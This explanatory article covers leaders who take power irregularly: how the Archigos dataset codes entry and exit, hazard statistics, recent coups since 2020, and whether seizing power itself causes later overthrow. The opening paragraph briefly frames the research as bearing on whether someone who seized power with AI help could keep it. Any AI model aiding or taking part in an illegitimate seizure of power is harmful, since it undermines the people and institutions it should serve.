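# Irregular entry into office and the survival of leaders who seize power

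## What counts as taking office irregularly?

A leader enters office irregularly by taking power in breach of the country's own rules, most often through a coup or rebellion. Such a leader is called a usurper, which here implies no moral judgement. Political scientists have traced irregular entries back to 1875, and study them mainly because usurpers lose office by force far more often than other leaders do. Recently, this pattern has also served as a starting point for asking whether someone who seized power with the help of artificial intelligence could expect to keep it.

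Samuel Doe of Liberia is a clear case of irregular entry. He was a master sergeant in the army when his faction overthrew the government on 12 April 1980. The faction opposed the political dominance of the Americo-Liberians, a small minority descended from American slaves, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's page *Military faction (forces of Samuel Doe)*. The president, William Tolbert, died in the coup. Doe promised a return to civilian rule and became president in 1985 through a fraudulent election. He faced numerous coup attempts, according to Infoplease's *Liberia*. Archontology's *Liberia*, a list of the country's heads of state, dates the end of his rule to 9 September 1990. Rebels captured him that day and killed him.

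### Who counts as the leader

Comparing Doe with thousands of other leaders requires deciding who really ruled each country, on which dates, and how each ruler took and left office. The Archigos dataset does this for the world's independent states. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza (2009) presented their dataset in *Introducing Archigos*, in a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. Version 4.1 ends on 31 December 2015, so it omits later coups. It has 3,409 records, according to peacesciencer's *Archigos* (2023), the documentation of a software package that redistributes part of the data. The University of Rochester's *Archigos* page provides this version with almost 900 pages of case notes. A newer collection, the Leader Survival Data, goes back to 1789, and *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes its variables.

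Goemans and colleagues complain that lists of leaders compiled before Archigos sometimes had two or more people ruling one country at once, left gaps between leaders, and recorded very little about anyone beyond the dates of entry and exit. They responded by looking for the effective leader, the person who actually exercised power.

The coders usually decide whom to treat as a country's leader by its system of government. They choose the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential one. In the mixed systems of Finland, France and Portugal, they choose the president, who typically controls foreign policy. In communist states, they generally choose the head of the party.

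The default fails when a ruler governs through a front man. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic was not formally president between 16 August 1938 and 18 May 1942, and a list of presidents would show him stepping down and later returning. Archigos codes him as the country's ruler throughout, because the presidents of those years served at his pleasure. A smaller version of the problem arises in Liberia in 1990, where Archontology lists an interim president from 2 September, a week before Doe's rule ended. A dataset of effective leaders must list one or the other for that week.

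Each record covers one continuous spell in office, and some spells last less than a day. A person who returns to power gets another record. Lars Løkke Rasmussen of Denmark, for example, has one that begins in 2009 and one that begins in 2015. A new title does not start a new spell if the same person keeps power, so Doe's spell continued when he went from chairman of a military council to president in January 1986.

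Archigos includes only people who became effective leaders. It has no record of plotters who never did, or of the failed attempts on Doe, so it cannot be used to measure how often would-be usurpers fail.

### Regular, irregular and imposed entries

Archigos codes each leader's entry into office as regular, irregular or a foreign imposition. An entry is regular if it followed the country's prevailing rules, conventions and norms, and irregular if it broke them, as in a coup. It is a foreign imposition if another state installed the leader directly.

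Whether a leader takes office regularly is judged by the country's own standard, which need not be democratic. François Duvalier, the dictator of Haiti, arranged for his son Jean-Claude to succeed him, and Jean-Claude took over in 1971. Goemans and colleagues cite that handover as a clear case of a change of leader without a change of regime, and they treat transfers to a designated successor as regular. A party chief whom a ruling committee picks behind closed doors can take office just as regularly as the winner of an election, even if the population had no say.

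Under a second rule, a leader who fills a vacancy created by violence still enters office regularly if the country's procedures provide for the succession. Archigos treats assassination as an irregular exit regardless of the killer's motive. John F. Kennedy's exit in 1963 was irregular, but Lyndon Johnson's entry was regular because the rules provided for the vice-president to succeed him. An interim leader whom the legislature appoints under the country's procedures also enters regularly.

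This is easy to accept in Johnson's case and harder in some others. If army officers force a president to resign and the vice-president takes over as the constitution prescribes, Archigos records a regular entry, even if the new leader owes his position entirely to the officers. The code describes only how the newcomer reached office, not how the office fell vacant, so the irregular entries understate the number of leaders whom force brought to power. An irregular entry can also follow a natural death, as in Guinea in December 2008, when soldiers seized power within hours of President Lansana Conté's death from illness.

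Foreign involvement also complicates classification. The United States helped to organise the 1953 coup against Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran, and many writers believe it was involved in the 1973 coup against Salvador Allende in Chile. Archigos records both men as having lost office irregularly, rather than as having been removed by another state, because domestic forces carried out the coups. The coders record removal by another state only when that state intervened directly, such as by a successful invasion. Similarly, they do not treat a leader as imposed by a foreign government just because it backed him or tried indirectly to influence the choice of leader. Augusto Pinochet, who came to power in the Chilean coup, therefore counts as an irregular entrant.

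Drawing the line here is practical because invasions are public, whereas covert support may stay secret for decades, and a code that depended on it would have to be revised as archives opened. The drawback is that "irregular" groups some rulers who would never have taken power without a foreign sponsor with others who had no outside help.

By these rules, 2,433 of the 3,025 spells in the 2009 article (about 80 percent) began regularly, 549 (18 percent) began irregularly, and 41 began by foreign imposition. The coders could not classify the remaining two.

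Those figures are shares of spells in office, and unstable countries add spells to the dataset much faster than countries whose leaders serve full terms. Haiti, for example, lost eight presidents in a row between December 1908 and July 1915. Goemans and colleagues report that four went into exile, one went to prison, one was executed, a bomb killed another, and a mob dragged the last from the French legation and tore him to pieces. So the figure of 18 percent does not mean that usurpers governed for 18 percent of the time or governed 18 percent of the countries.

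### What the irregular code leaves out

Irregular entry is a single code that covers coups, rebellions and uprisings. Fidel Castro came to power in Cuba in 1959 at the head of a guerrilla army. The Iranian revolution of 1979 brought in a new leadership after mass protest. Samuel Doe seized power in Liberia in 1980 with a group of soldiers. All three count as irregular entries, as does the case of an officer who removes the head of his own junta and changes nothing else.

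The entry code also leaves out who organised the seizure, which is its most important omission for explaining why usurpers fall. It doesn't distinguish a rebel commander from a sergeant who takes the presidential mansion. The commander arrives with an army that he built and that answers to him, while the sergeant has only the comrades who joined him that night, and they now know how to seize power.

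Archigos records exits in much more detail than entries. For leaders who lost office irregularly after 1918, it records what kind of actor removed them, such as protesters, rebels or soldiers, and whether foreign support was involved. The peacesciencer subset of version 4.1 has one column for entry and two for exit. A researcher can recover part of the missing information from the previous leader's record. If soldiers removed that leader and the next one entered irregularly, the next one probably came in by a military coup. But the people who remove a ruler do not always choose his replacement, and the 2009 article still lacked the detailed codes for 148 leaders who lost office irregularly before 1919. According to the Rochester page, future versions will have finer codings of entry. The political scientists Jun Koga Sudduth and Curtis Bell have produced a finer classification of their own.

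Leaders who entered office lawfully and then overstayed by unconstitutional means keep their original code of regular entry. The dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival* studies these leaders alongside coup leaders.

The code is coarse, but it captures much that other measures miss. Polity, a dataset that scores countries from −10 for the most autocratic to +10 for the most democratic, shows little change after the Cuban and Iranian revolutions. Cuba went from −9 to −7 and Iran from −10 to −6, since each was an autocracy before and after. Goemans and colleagues instead looked for an irregular exit with an irregular entry within twelve months, and found 245 such cases among 11,896 yearly observations. The Polity scores showed 190 moves into or out of democracy over the same observations. Only 15 observations appeared in both groups. Most violent changes of leadership therefore replaced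 one non-democratic government with another, and would be missed by someone looking only at democracy scores.

### Tenure, hazard and competing risks

Tenure is the time a leader spends in office in one continuous spell. The median tenure in Archigos is 729 days, or about two years. The mean is 1,523 days, a little over four years, because a minority of very long reigns raise it. One leader in twenty lasts less than three weeks, and one in twenty lasts more than sixteen years. Doe's tenure of ten years and five months was more than five times the median.

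An average of this kind doesn't show when leaders are most at risk, so researchers usually work with the hazard, which is the chance of losing office in a given period for leaders who have lasted until then. If 100 leaders take office on the same day and 10% of those still in office fall each year, ten fall in the first year and nine of the remaining 90 fall in the second, leaving 81. About 73 remain after the third year, 66 after the fourth and 59 after the fifth (100 × 0.9⁵). The total loss is 41 rather than 50 because the group at risk shrinks each year. The hazard is constant in this example, but real hazards can change from year to year.

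Now suppose the data end after the fifth year. The 59 survivors have lasted at least five years, but nobody can tell from the data how much longer they will last or how they will leave office, a problem called censoring. The version of Archigos in the 2009 article has 169 leaders who were still in office when the records ended.

Leaving out the leaders still in office when the data end would be a serious mistake. The 41 leaders who fell lasted 2.8 years on average, counting the year of the fall as a full year. If the hazard, the chance that a leader still in office falls in a given year, held steady at one in ten, the whole group would eventually average ten years. The leaders with unfinished spells are disproportionately the durable ones, so dropping them makes office look far more precarious than it is. Calculating hazards avoids this problem because each survivor counts as at risk for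 every year up to the end of the data and then leaves the calculation without being recorded as a fall.

The date a dataset ends can greatly affect how it records a leader's survival. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya by a coup in 1969, and a rebellion overthrew and killed him in 2011. Data that end in 2004 show him as a usurper with 35 years in office and no exit, while data that run to 2015 include his overthrow.

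The last term is competing risks. A leader may lose an election, die of natural causes or fall to a coup, and whichever happens first prevents anyone from observing the others. Exits are worth separating because their consequences for the leader differ greatly. Of the leaders in the 2009 article who left office regularly, 93 percent suffered no punishment in the following year. Of those removed irregularly, 19 percent went unpunished, about 43 percent went into exile, 18 percent went to prison, and 20 percent died.

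The ten annual exits in the example therefore need to be split into regular and irregular ones. If seven are regular and three irregular, the two hazards are 7 percent and 3 percent. They still add up to 10 percent, so 59 leaders still remain after five years. Of the 41 who have gone, about 29 left regularly and 12 irregularly.

The number of leaders who fall irregularly depends on both the regular and the irregular hazard. The table keeps the irregular hazard at 3 percent and changes only the regular one. All the figures are invented.

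| Regular exits a year, per 100 in office | Irregular exits a year, per 100 in office | Still in office after five years | Left regularly | Left irregularly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86 | 0 | 14 |
| 7 | 3 | 59 | 29 | 12 |
| 27 | 3 | 17 | 75 | 8 |

A leader in the first row is no more likely to face a coup in any given year than a leader in the third. But 14 of the first group fall irregularly within five years, against 8 of the third, because elections and term limits remove most leaders in the third group before anyone tries to overthrow them. Many usurpers never submit to an election they could lose, so they resemble the first row, and counting how many are eventually overthrown will exaggerate their yearly risk relative to that of elected leaders. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict*, address this by estimating a separate hazard for each way of leaving office.

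## How long do leaders who seize power last, and how do they fall?

About half of the leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left it irregularly, compared with about one in seven of those who entered by the rules. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) gives the counts, which come from the Archigos dataset.

| Manner of entry | Leaders | Left irregularly | Other outcomes | Share that left irregularly |
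|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 308 | 158 | 150 | 51.3% |
| Regular | 1,472 | 213 | 1,259 | 14.5% |

Usurpers in these data were about 3.5 times as likely as regular entrants to leave irregularly. This is the risk ratio, the share of usurpers who left irregularly divided by the same share for regular entrants. The odds ratio uses the number of irregular exits relative to all other outcomes. These odds were 158 to 150 for usurpers, or slightly more than one to one, and 213 to 1,259 for regular entrants, or about one to six. Dividing the usurpers' odds by the regular entrants' odds gives an odds ratio of about 6.2.

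The odds ratio is larger than the ratio of probabilities because irregular exit is so common among usurpers. For a rare outcome, the two ratios would be almost the same. Some statistical models of leader survival produce odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If usurpers were 6.2 times as likely as others to leave irregularly, 90 percent of them would have done so.

Goemans and colleagues had already reported, using data from 1875 to 2004, that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly. They do not give the percentage for each group, but their totals allow a rough estimate. If the ratio were exactly three, their 577 irregular exits would mean that about 42 percent of usurpers and 14 percent of regular entrants left irregularly. These figures are close to Zhu's, but the two findings are not independent because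 the periods they cover overlap by sixty years.

Zhu attributes 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66 percent, to coups. (The total is three higher than the table's, probably because of leaders whom foreign states had installed.) Zhu's dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, gives a total of only about 145 irregular exits for the same dataset and years. The higher figure is more credible, because Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, count 227 irregular exits among dictators alone. Of the 773 leaders they studied, who took control of non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016, coups removed 149, protests 31, rebellions 28 and assassins 19.

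Of the 150 usurpers with other outcomes, some died in office, some retired, and some handed over power as they had promised. Zhu cites the officers who took over Niger in 2010 and soon restored civilian rule. Archigos has much less detail on these quieter departures. *Regular Turnover Details*, which accompanies newer data on regular exits, argues that Archigos gives an incomplete picture because it concentrates on violent and dramatic departures.

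The 150 also include usurpers who were still in office when the data ended, such as Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, who seized power in 1989. The army removed him in April 2019. The 51 percent is therefore a minimum and could rise as the remaining leaders leave office.

The same is true of the 14.5 percent, so the ratio between the two may hardly change. If, hypothetically, 30 usurpers and 150 regular entrants were still in office at the end of 2015, leaving them out would raise the shares to 57 and 16 percent, and the risk ratio would stay at 3.5.

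### How long they stay

How long leaders last has to be measured separately from how they leave, because a leader can fall violently after a long reign, as Gaddafi did after 42 years, or leave peacefully after a short one, as Niger's officers did. The figures for length of tenure are less dramatic than those for manner of exit.

Zhu finds that leaders who entered by coup lasted about 5.4 years on average. That is somewhat longer than the mean of 4.2 years for all leaders in Archigos, whose median is two years.

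The comparison makes coup leaders' tenures look relatively long for two reasons. First, Zhu counts a takeover as successful only if it lasted at least six months, whereas the coup researchers Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne require seven days. The 5.4-year average therefore excludes a leader removed by a counter-coup in the fourth month, for example, while Archigos has no such minimum. Second, the Archigos average includes democratic leaders, who often leave because of elections or term limits.

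Sudduth and Bell make a fairer comparison by looking only at dictatorships. About 60 percent of the dictators who came to power by coup, civil war or protest were still in office three years later, which was not significantly different from the share among dictators who entered by their country's normal procedures.

The sample leaves out leaders who held power for less than a week, and the main analysis also leaves out 93 "placeholders", short-lived leaders who only filled a gap. Including the placeholders raises the estimated chance of voluntary resignation and lowers the estimated chance of every kind of irregular removal, but does not substantially change the main findings.

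The 60 percent figure also fits fairly well with Zhu's average of 5.4 years in office. If the same fraction of those still in office left each year, by any route, 60 percent survival after three years would mean that about 16 percent left annually and that leaders lasted just under six years on average.

The choice of comparison group partly explains how survival can be so similar when the manner of exit differs so much. Zhu's 1,472 regular entrants include the leaders of democracies, who seldom fall to coups, while Sudduth and Bell compare dictators with dictators. A large part of the raw gap could therefore come from the kind of country in which usurpers appear, which statistical controls are meant to test. The way a leader took power is also related to the kind of removal he later faces, so leaders with similar survival rates can fall in different ways.

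Zhu mainly compares coup leaders with leaders who carried out an "autocoup", meaning that they stayed in office by illegitimate or unconstitutional means. Autocoup leaders lasted about 10.8 years after the autocoup, twice as long as coup leaders. The difference is statistically significant in a log-rank test, which compares two groups' survival over the whole period.

Zhu argues that the route to power affects how long a leader lasts, because a coup leader has to build a new balance of power while an incumbent keeps most of the old one. But an incumbent who overstays has already survived a spell in office and shown that he can control his army and ministers, while a new coup leader has shown only that he could remove someone else. Some of the five-year gap would therefore appear even if the autocoup did nothing for the incumbent's security.

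The newer Leader Survival Data should eventually allow better comparisons over a longer period. They record, among other things, each leader's relationship to his predecessor and how he was chosen in practice. Anyone who uses them to measure tenure will have to join some records first because, according to Chatterton and colleagues, a leader gets a new row when his type of office changes, even if he never stops ruling. Samuel Doe's move from chairman of a military council to president could split his ten years in power into two shorter entries. Permanent codes to identify each person are still in preparation.

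### The yearly risk, and how it changes

The 51 percent in Zhu's table is a share of leaders, not a yearly hazard. Calculating a yearly hazard requires the total time the leaders spent in office.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often each group lost power irregularly. If the 308 usurpers lasted an average of 5.4 years, they ruled for about 1,660 years in total, and their 158 irregular exits equal 9.5 per 100 years of rule. For the 1,472 regular entrants, the nearest available average is the 4.2 years for all leaders in Archigos, which gives about 6,140 years of rule and 3.5 irregular exits per 100 years.

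The ratio of the two rates is 2.7, lower than the 3.5 obtained from the shares, because on these figures usurpers stayed in office longer and so had more time to be overthrown. The estimate combines samples with different dates and inclusion rules, so 2.7 is too rough to quote as a finding, but it does show that the simple shares overstate the ratio.

A single rate also doesn't show whether a leader's risk of losing office changes over time. In *Of Time and Power* (1991), Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle used one of the earlier lists of leaders that Archigos was built to improve on. They found that the risk falls the longer a leader stays in office, so a leader who has lasted ten years is less likely to lose office in the next year than one who has just arrived.

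Goemans and colleagues likewise report that, in their preliminary analyses, the effect of irregular entry is usually strong at first and then fades. They advise researchers to include the time since entry in their models along with the manner of entry. A leader who seized power twenty years ago may have little in common with one who seized it this year, even though both have the same code for manner of entry.

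A usurper may become safer the longer he survives, since he has time to appoint loyal officers and get rid of rivals. But a fall in the average risk doesn't prove this, because the average can fall even if no individual's risk changes. Suppose there are 100 new rulers, half of them weak, with a 30 percent chance of falling each year, and half of them strong, with a 5 percent chance. In the first year the average risk is 17.5 percent. By the start of the fifth year only about 12 weak rulers remain, against about 41 strong ones, so the average risk has dropped to under 11 percent even though each remaining ruler is in as much danger as when he took power.

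The risk of losing office probably falls over time both because rulers become more secure and because weak rulers are removed early, but the decline alone cannot show how much each contributes. The difference matters for predicting a new usurper's fate. If time itself brings safety, he needs to get through a dangerous early period. If the risk falls only because weak rulers leave early, waiting will not help him unless he was strong to begin with.

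### Leaders installed since 2020

Archigos does not cover the leaders whom coups have brought to power since 2020, so they offer a small test of the pattern. The table lists nine such leaders from eight countries.

| Country | Leader | Date of coup | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Min Aung Hlaing | 1 February 2021 | Became president, 10 April 2026 |
| Mali | Assimi Goïta | 24 May 2021, after an earlier coup on 18 August 2020 | In office, 24 November 2026 |
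| Guinea | Mamady Doumbouya | 5 September 2021 | Won presidential election, 28 December 2025 |
| Burkina Faso | Paul-Henri Damiba | 24 January 2022 | Fell to a coup, 30 September 2022 |
| Burkina Faso | Ibrahim Traoré | 30 September 2022 | In office, 5 November 2026 |
| Niger | Abdourahamane Tiani | 26 July 2023 | In office, 5 November 2026 |
| Gabon | Brice Oligui Nguema | 30 August 2023 | Won presidential election, 12 April 2025 |
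| Madagascar | Michael Randrianirina | 14 October 2025 | Took oath as transitional president, 17 October 2025 |
| Guinea-Bissau | Horta N'tam | 26 November 2025 | In office, 26 November 2026 |

The entries for Gabon and Madagascar are more than a year old and the one for Guinea almost a year old, so they do not establish who governs those countries now. The table leaves out Chad, where Mahamat Déby took over in 2021 after his father died of wounds from fighting rebels, because writers disagree about whether to call that a coup. It also leaves out Sudan, because General Burhan already headed the ruling council before his coup of October 2021.

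Goïta, Traoré and Tiani are allies in the Alliance of Sahel States. Goïta visited the other two on 5 November 2026 (allAfrica, *Afrique*, 2026) and met his military chiefs on 24 November (Hessoun, *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires*, 2026).

Damiba is the only one of the nine known to have fallen. He was a lieutenant colonel when soldiers overthrew Burkina Faso's elected president, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, in January 2022. The army was doing badly in a war against jihadist insurgents. In November 2021 an attack on a gendarmerie post at Inata, in the north, killed about fifty people, and reports that the men there had run short of food angered soldiers. Damiba's junta, the Patriotic Movement for Safeguard and Restoration, justified its coup by Kaboré's failure to stop the insurgents, which gave the country and the junta's own officers a standard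 by which to judge Damiba.

The attacks continued under him. On 26 September 2022 insurgents ambushed a convoy taking supplies to the besieged town of Djibo and killed more than thirty soldiers and civilians. Four days later, shooting broke out before dawn in the capital, Ouagadougou. That evening soldiers announced on state television that Captain Ibrahim Traoré, a 34-year-old artillery officer, had replaced Damiba as head of the movement. They dissolved the government, suspended the constitution and blamed Damiba for the worsening security. Traoré belonged to the same junta and had supported the January coup.

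Damiba did not give up at once. The new rulers accused him of preparing a counter-attack from a French military base, which he and France denied, and crowds attacked French buildings. On 2 October religious and community leaders negotiated his resignation. His conditions included a guarantee of his safety and a commitment to keep the existing timetable for returning to civilian rule. He then left for Togo. Traoré took the oath as transitional president on 21 October.

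Damiba ruled for 249 days, about a third of the median tenure in Archigos. He both entered and left office irregularly, and the coup that removed him left the junta's movement in power under a new head, Traoré. Archigos has a separate exit category for power struggles within the military that leave a junta or military council in place, and Damiba's fall resembles those cases. Traoré has now lasted more than six times as long as Damiba, although both took power by coup in the same country and the same year.

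Mali may offer a second case, depending on who counts as the effective leader. After the coup of August 2020, Goïta's officers made Bah N'Daw, a retired colonel, interim president, with Goïta as his deputy. In May 2021 N'Daw named a cabinet that left out two members of the junta. Soldiers arrested him within hours, and Goïta took the presidency. If N'Daw was the real ruler, he was a coup-installed leader who fell to another coup after eight months. If he was a front man, Goïta had been the effective leader since August 2020 and stayed in power.

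Tiani nearly joined them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : Tiani rassure Goïta après le rapprochement avec l'Algérie* (2026) dates a coup attempt in Niger's capital to 28–29 August 2026. Two weeks later Tiani appointed a new armed forces chief after a deadly mutiny threatened the junta's hold on power, according to ABC News' *Niger’s junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026). He had been in office for three years and a month by the end of August, so if the attempt had succeeded, he would have counted as a survivor on Sudduth and Bell's three-year measure and as an irregular exit in Zhu's table.

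Some of the others have stayed in office while controlling little of the country, or have held elections to stay in power. Min Aung Hlaing became president of Myanmar after an election held only in areas where the military had some control. Formosa Deportiva's *Forgotten conflicts* (2026) cites an estimate that his side controls about 21 percent of the territory. His tenure still runs from 2021 despite the new title. Doumbouya and Oligui Nguema have also won presidential elections since their coups. Their entries still count as irregular, but if either man later lost an election and left office, his exit would count as regular.

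In Guinea-Bissau, N'tam promised to hand over to civilians within a year. allAfrica's *Guinea Bissau* (2026) reports that on the first anniversary of the coup, his junta postponed the presidential election to November 2028. Opposition figures had suspected that the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, staged the coup himself to escape defeat at the polls, but he has always denied it. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) describes a purge of Embaló's associates after he announced in October that he would return and run.

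Only one of the nine leaders is known to have fallen, a much smaller share than Zhu's 51 percent, but most of these spells are unfinished. Up to the dates in the last column, the nine had ruled for about 26 years in total. At the rough rate of 9.5 irregular exits per 100 years of rule, two or three falls would be expected in that time. Even if that rate applied to all nine, there would be about a three in ten chance of seeing one fall or none. Counting N'Daw would raise the number of falls to two, and if the failed plot in Niger had succeeded, there would have been three, which would put the group above the historical rate.

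The three-year measure is no more decisive. Six of the nine took power more than three years ago and are known to have been either in or out of office at the three-year mark. Five of those six were still in office. At Sudduth and Bell's rate of 60 percent, the expected number is three or four, but five or more would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

Both calculations assume that the leaders' outcomes are independent, but they are linked. Traoré could take power only because Damiba fell. He, Goïta and Tiani support one another and share Russia as their main security partner, so a change in Moscow could weaken all three at once. Eight of the nine leaders are in Africa, and most of them took power in countries that had seen coups before.

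## Is irregular entry a cause of later overthrow or a sign of an unstable country?

William Tolbert, Liberia's vice-president, became president under the constitution when President William Tubman died in 1971. Less than nine years later, Tolbert died in the coup that brought Samuel Doe to power, and rebels killed Doe ten years after that. Both men lost power violently, although only Doe had seized it, so Doe's fall may have owed less to his coup than to Liberia's instability.

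One explanation for the high rate of irregular exit among usurpers is that seizing power is itself dangerous. A usurper has shown that force can win the office, and he has broken the rules that might have protected him. The rival explanation is that poverty, weak institutions and a history of coups make both irregular entry and irregular exit more likely. If so, these conditions create or exaggerate the link between the two, a problem statisticians call confounding.

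Both explanations can be partly right. How much each contributes matters most when predicting cases unlike those in the historical record. A usurper in a rich and settled country would still be in danger if seizing power is dangerous in itself, but he might be much safer than past rates of overthrow suggest if the danger comes from a country's instability.

### How the mix of regimes can produce the pattern

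A hypothetical example shows how large the effect of confounding could be. Suppose that 50 percent of dictators and 5 percent of democratic leaders lose office irregularly, regardless of how they entered. Suppose also that 95 percent of irregular entrants rule dictatorships, compared with 25 percent of regular entrants.

| Entry | Regime | Leaders | Left irregularly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
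| Irregular | Dictatorship | 380 | 190 | 50% |
| Irregular | Democracy | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Irregular | Both | 400 | 191 | 48% |
| Regular | Dictatorship | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Regular | Democracy | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Regular | Both | 1,200 | 195 | 16% |

In this example, usurpers and regular entrants run the same risk within each type of regime, but when the regimes are pooled, usurpers appear 2.9 times as likely to fall irregularly. Zhu's real figures, 51 and 14.5 percent, are not far from those in the example. The raw ratio therefore cannot rule out that the real pattern arises this way, though the example doesn't prove that it does.

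One remedy is to compare dictators only with other dictators, as Sudduth and Bell did, but this can remove part of the effect of seizing power. Chile was a democracy until Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973. If he was at greater risk of overthrow partly because he had abolished the elections that could have replaced him peacefully, the coup caused that added risk. Comparing him only with other dictators would treat it as a feature of Chile instead. A researcher who wants to measure the full effect of the seizure should therefore compare leaders whose countries had similar regimes before those leaders took office.

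### Poverty and the coup trap

Poverty is another plausible confounder. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and concluded that poverty was the common factor in coups. Poverty may make coups more likely, but coups may also keep countries poor, for instance by driving away investors. Londregan and Poole therefore modelled the chance of a coup and income growth together, so that each could affect the other.

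They found that income strongly affected the chance of a coup, while coups had little effect on later growth. Even after accounting for this two-way relationship, they found that a country that had suffered a coup was more likely to suffer another, a pattern known as the coup trap.

The Globalist describes a classic study of the coup trap, probably this one, in which each doubling of income per head cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. At those rates, a country eight times as rich as another (three doublings) would have between 3 percent (0.3³) and 22 percent (0.6³) of the poorer country's chance of a successful coup. With differences that large, usurpers will cluster in poor countries, where leaders who entered by the rules are also at high risk.

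Past coups can predict future ones without causing them, so the coup trap does not by itself show that seizures cause later overthrows, even though it seems to support that view. In a hypothetical set of 200 countries, 100 are fragile and have a 10 percent chance of a coup each year, 100 are stable and have a 1 percent chance, and a coup never changes either figure. In a typical year, eleven countries have coups, ten of them fragile. The following year, those eleven have an average risk of 9.2 percent, against 5.3 percent for the other 189. Their average risk is higher only because more of them were fragile to begin with. Controlling for income solves this problem only to the extent that income separates fragile countries from stable ones, and an army's habit of interfering in politics may not show up in income figures.

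The coup trap, the idea that one coup makes another more likely, describes the risk to a country rather than to a particular leader. If other officers learn from a successful coup that force works, they are a danger to a civilian president elected five years later as well as to the officer who seized power. Researchers can show that seizing power adds to a leader's own risk only by comparing leaders who did so with leaders who entered regularly in similar conditions. Sudduth and Bell later revised the idea of the coup trap by looking at how each dictator had come to power.

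### What remains after allowing for the country

Goemans (2008) made a comparison of this kind in *Which Way Out?*, using an early version of the Archigos data. His sample covers 2,130 leaders of 164 countries from 1919 to 2003, with one record for each calendar year a leader was in power (10,938 records). Of these leaders, 1,319 lost office regularly, 477 irregularly and 177 through death or ill health, while 157 were still in office when the data ended. The irregular group includes 43 leaders whom foreign forces removed, and Archigos now codes such cases separately.

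Goemans estimated separate hazard models for regular and irregular removal, each treating leaders who left by the other route as censored. This works only if the two risks are independent after accounting for the measured variables. He ran two tests that supported this assumption, but it may still fail in individual cases, such as when a ruler resigns because he expects a coup.

Each model has the same form:

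hazard = baseline × country term × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline changes with time in office and is the same for all leaders. The x's are measured characteristics, such as the type of regime, income per head, economic growth, population, civil war, the leader's age and his manner of entry. Each b measures how strongly a characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. In the irregular model, the coefficient for a mixed regime, one between autocracy and democracy, is 0.464. The leader of a mixed regime therefore faces exp(0.464), or about 1.6, times the risk of an otherwise similar autocrat. The leader of a parliamentary democracy faces about half the autocrat's risk. Economic growth, openness to trade and higher income are also associated with a lower risk, though the evidence for income is weaker.

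The country term represents fragility that these characteristics don't capture. Its average is 1, and a country with a value of 1.5 loses leaders irregularly 50 percent more often than these characteristics predict. In Goemans's model, the term has a variance of 0.256, or a standard deviation of about 0.5, so values around 1.5 are not unusual.

The main hazard models in the later book by Chiozza and Goemans concentrate on international conflict and leave out manner of entry. For forcible removal, a closely related outcome, the variance of the country term is 0.770 across nearly the same number of records. The variance is only a third as large in the 2008 model, which adds regime, income, entry and several other variables. This suggests that much of what makes some countries dangerous for their leaders is associated with these variables. But because Goemans added entry together with the rest,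 we cannot tell from the drop whether usurpers fall because of how they took power or because they govern poor countries with unstable regimes.

The coefficients for entry itself answer that more directly. Irregular entry has a coefficient of 6.748, with a standard error of 0.501, and a second coefficient of −0.929, with a standard error of 0.072, multiplies the logarithm of time in office. Together they give the hazard ratio, the usurper's risk divided by that of a similar regular entrant who has been in office equally long:

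hazard ratio = exp(6.748 − 0.929 × ln t)

Goemans does not state the unit of t, but his published survival figures are consistent only with days. The ratio is about 3.5 after one year, 1.9 after two and 1.3 after three, and it reaches 1 just before the end of the fourth year.

The formula is unreliable far outside this range because its logarithmic term keeps falling over time, whether or not the real risk does. It gives a ratio of more than 800 on the first day in office, and after four years it implies that usurpers are safer than regular entrants, by a margin that grows with time.

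Goemans also calculated the chances of survival for typical leaders who stayed out of international conflict. The table shows his figures converted to chances of irregular removal.

| Regime | One year, regular entry | One year, irregular entry | Five years, regular entry | Five years, irregular entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.6% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 4.5% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 33.2% |
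| Transitional | 4.9% | 16.3% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Presidential democracy | 1.6% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

In every type of regime, leaders who seized power are more than three times as likely as regular entrants to lose office irregularly in the first year. Over five years, they are about one and a half times as likely. By then, the type of regime matters at least as much as the manner of entry. A leader who entered office by the rules in a mixed regime has a slightly higher risk than an autocrat who seized power.

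The rows for democracies need particular caution because the model applies the same hazard ratio to every regime, and few usurpers have governed parliamentary democracies. The 3.3 percent figure therefore depends largely on how usurpers fared under other regimes, which seriously limits its use for predicting what would happen to a usurper in a rich, settled democracy.

The decline over time matches the preliminary finding of Goemans and colleagues that the effect of irregular entry fades, though the two results come from overlapping data and are not independent. A permanent weakness of the country cannot easily explain the decline, because such a weakness would endanger a leader as much in his fifth year as in his first.

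A temporary crisis could also explain this fading, however. A lost war or an economic collapse may make a seizure possible, threaten the new ruler for another year or two, and then pass. The early removal of weak usurpers would also lower the ratio. The fading would be expected if seizing power endangered a leader for a few years, but it does not establish that seizing power has this effect.

Leaders who enter irregularly also face a higher risk of regular removal, though the difference is much smaller. After a year, their risk is about 1.2 times that of leaders who entered regularly, and the difference disappears before the end of the second year. Some of those who leave early are probably officers who took power intending to hand it over. Others may have been weak in every respect, which would fit an explanation based on general instability.

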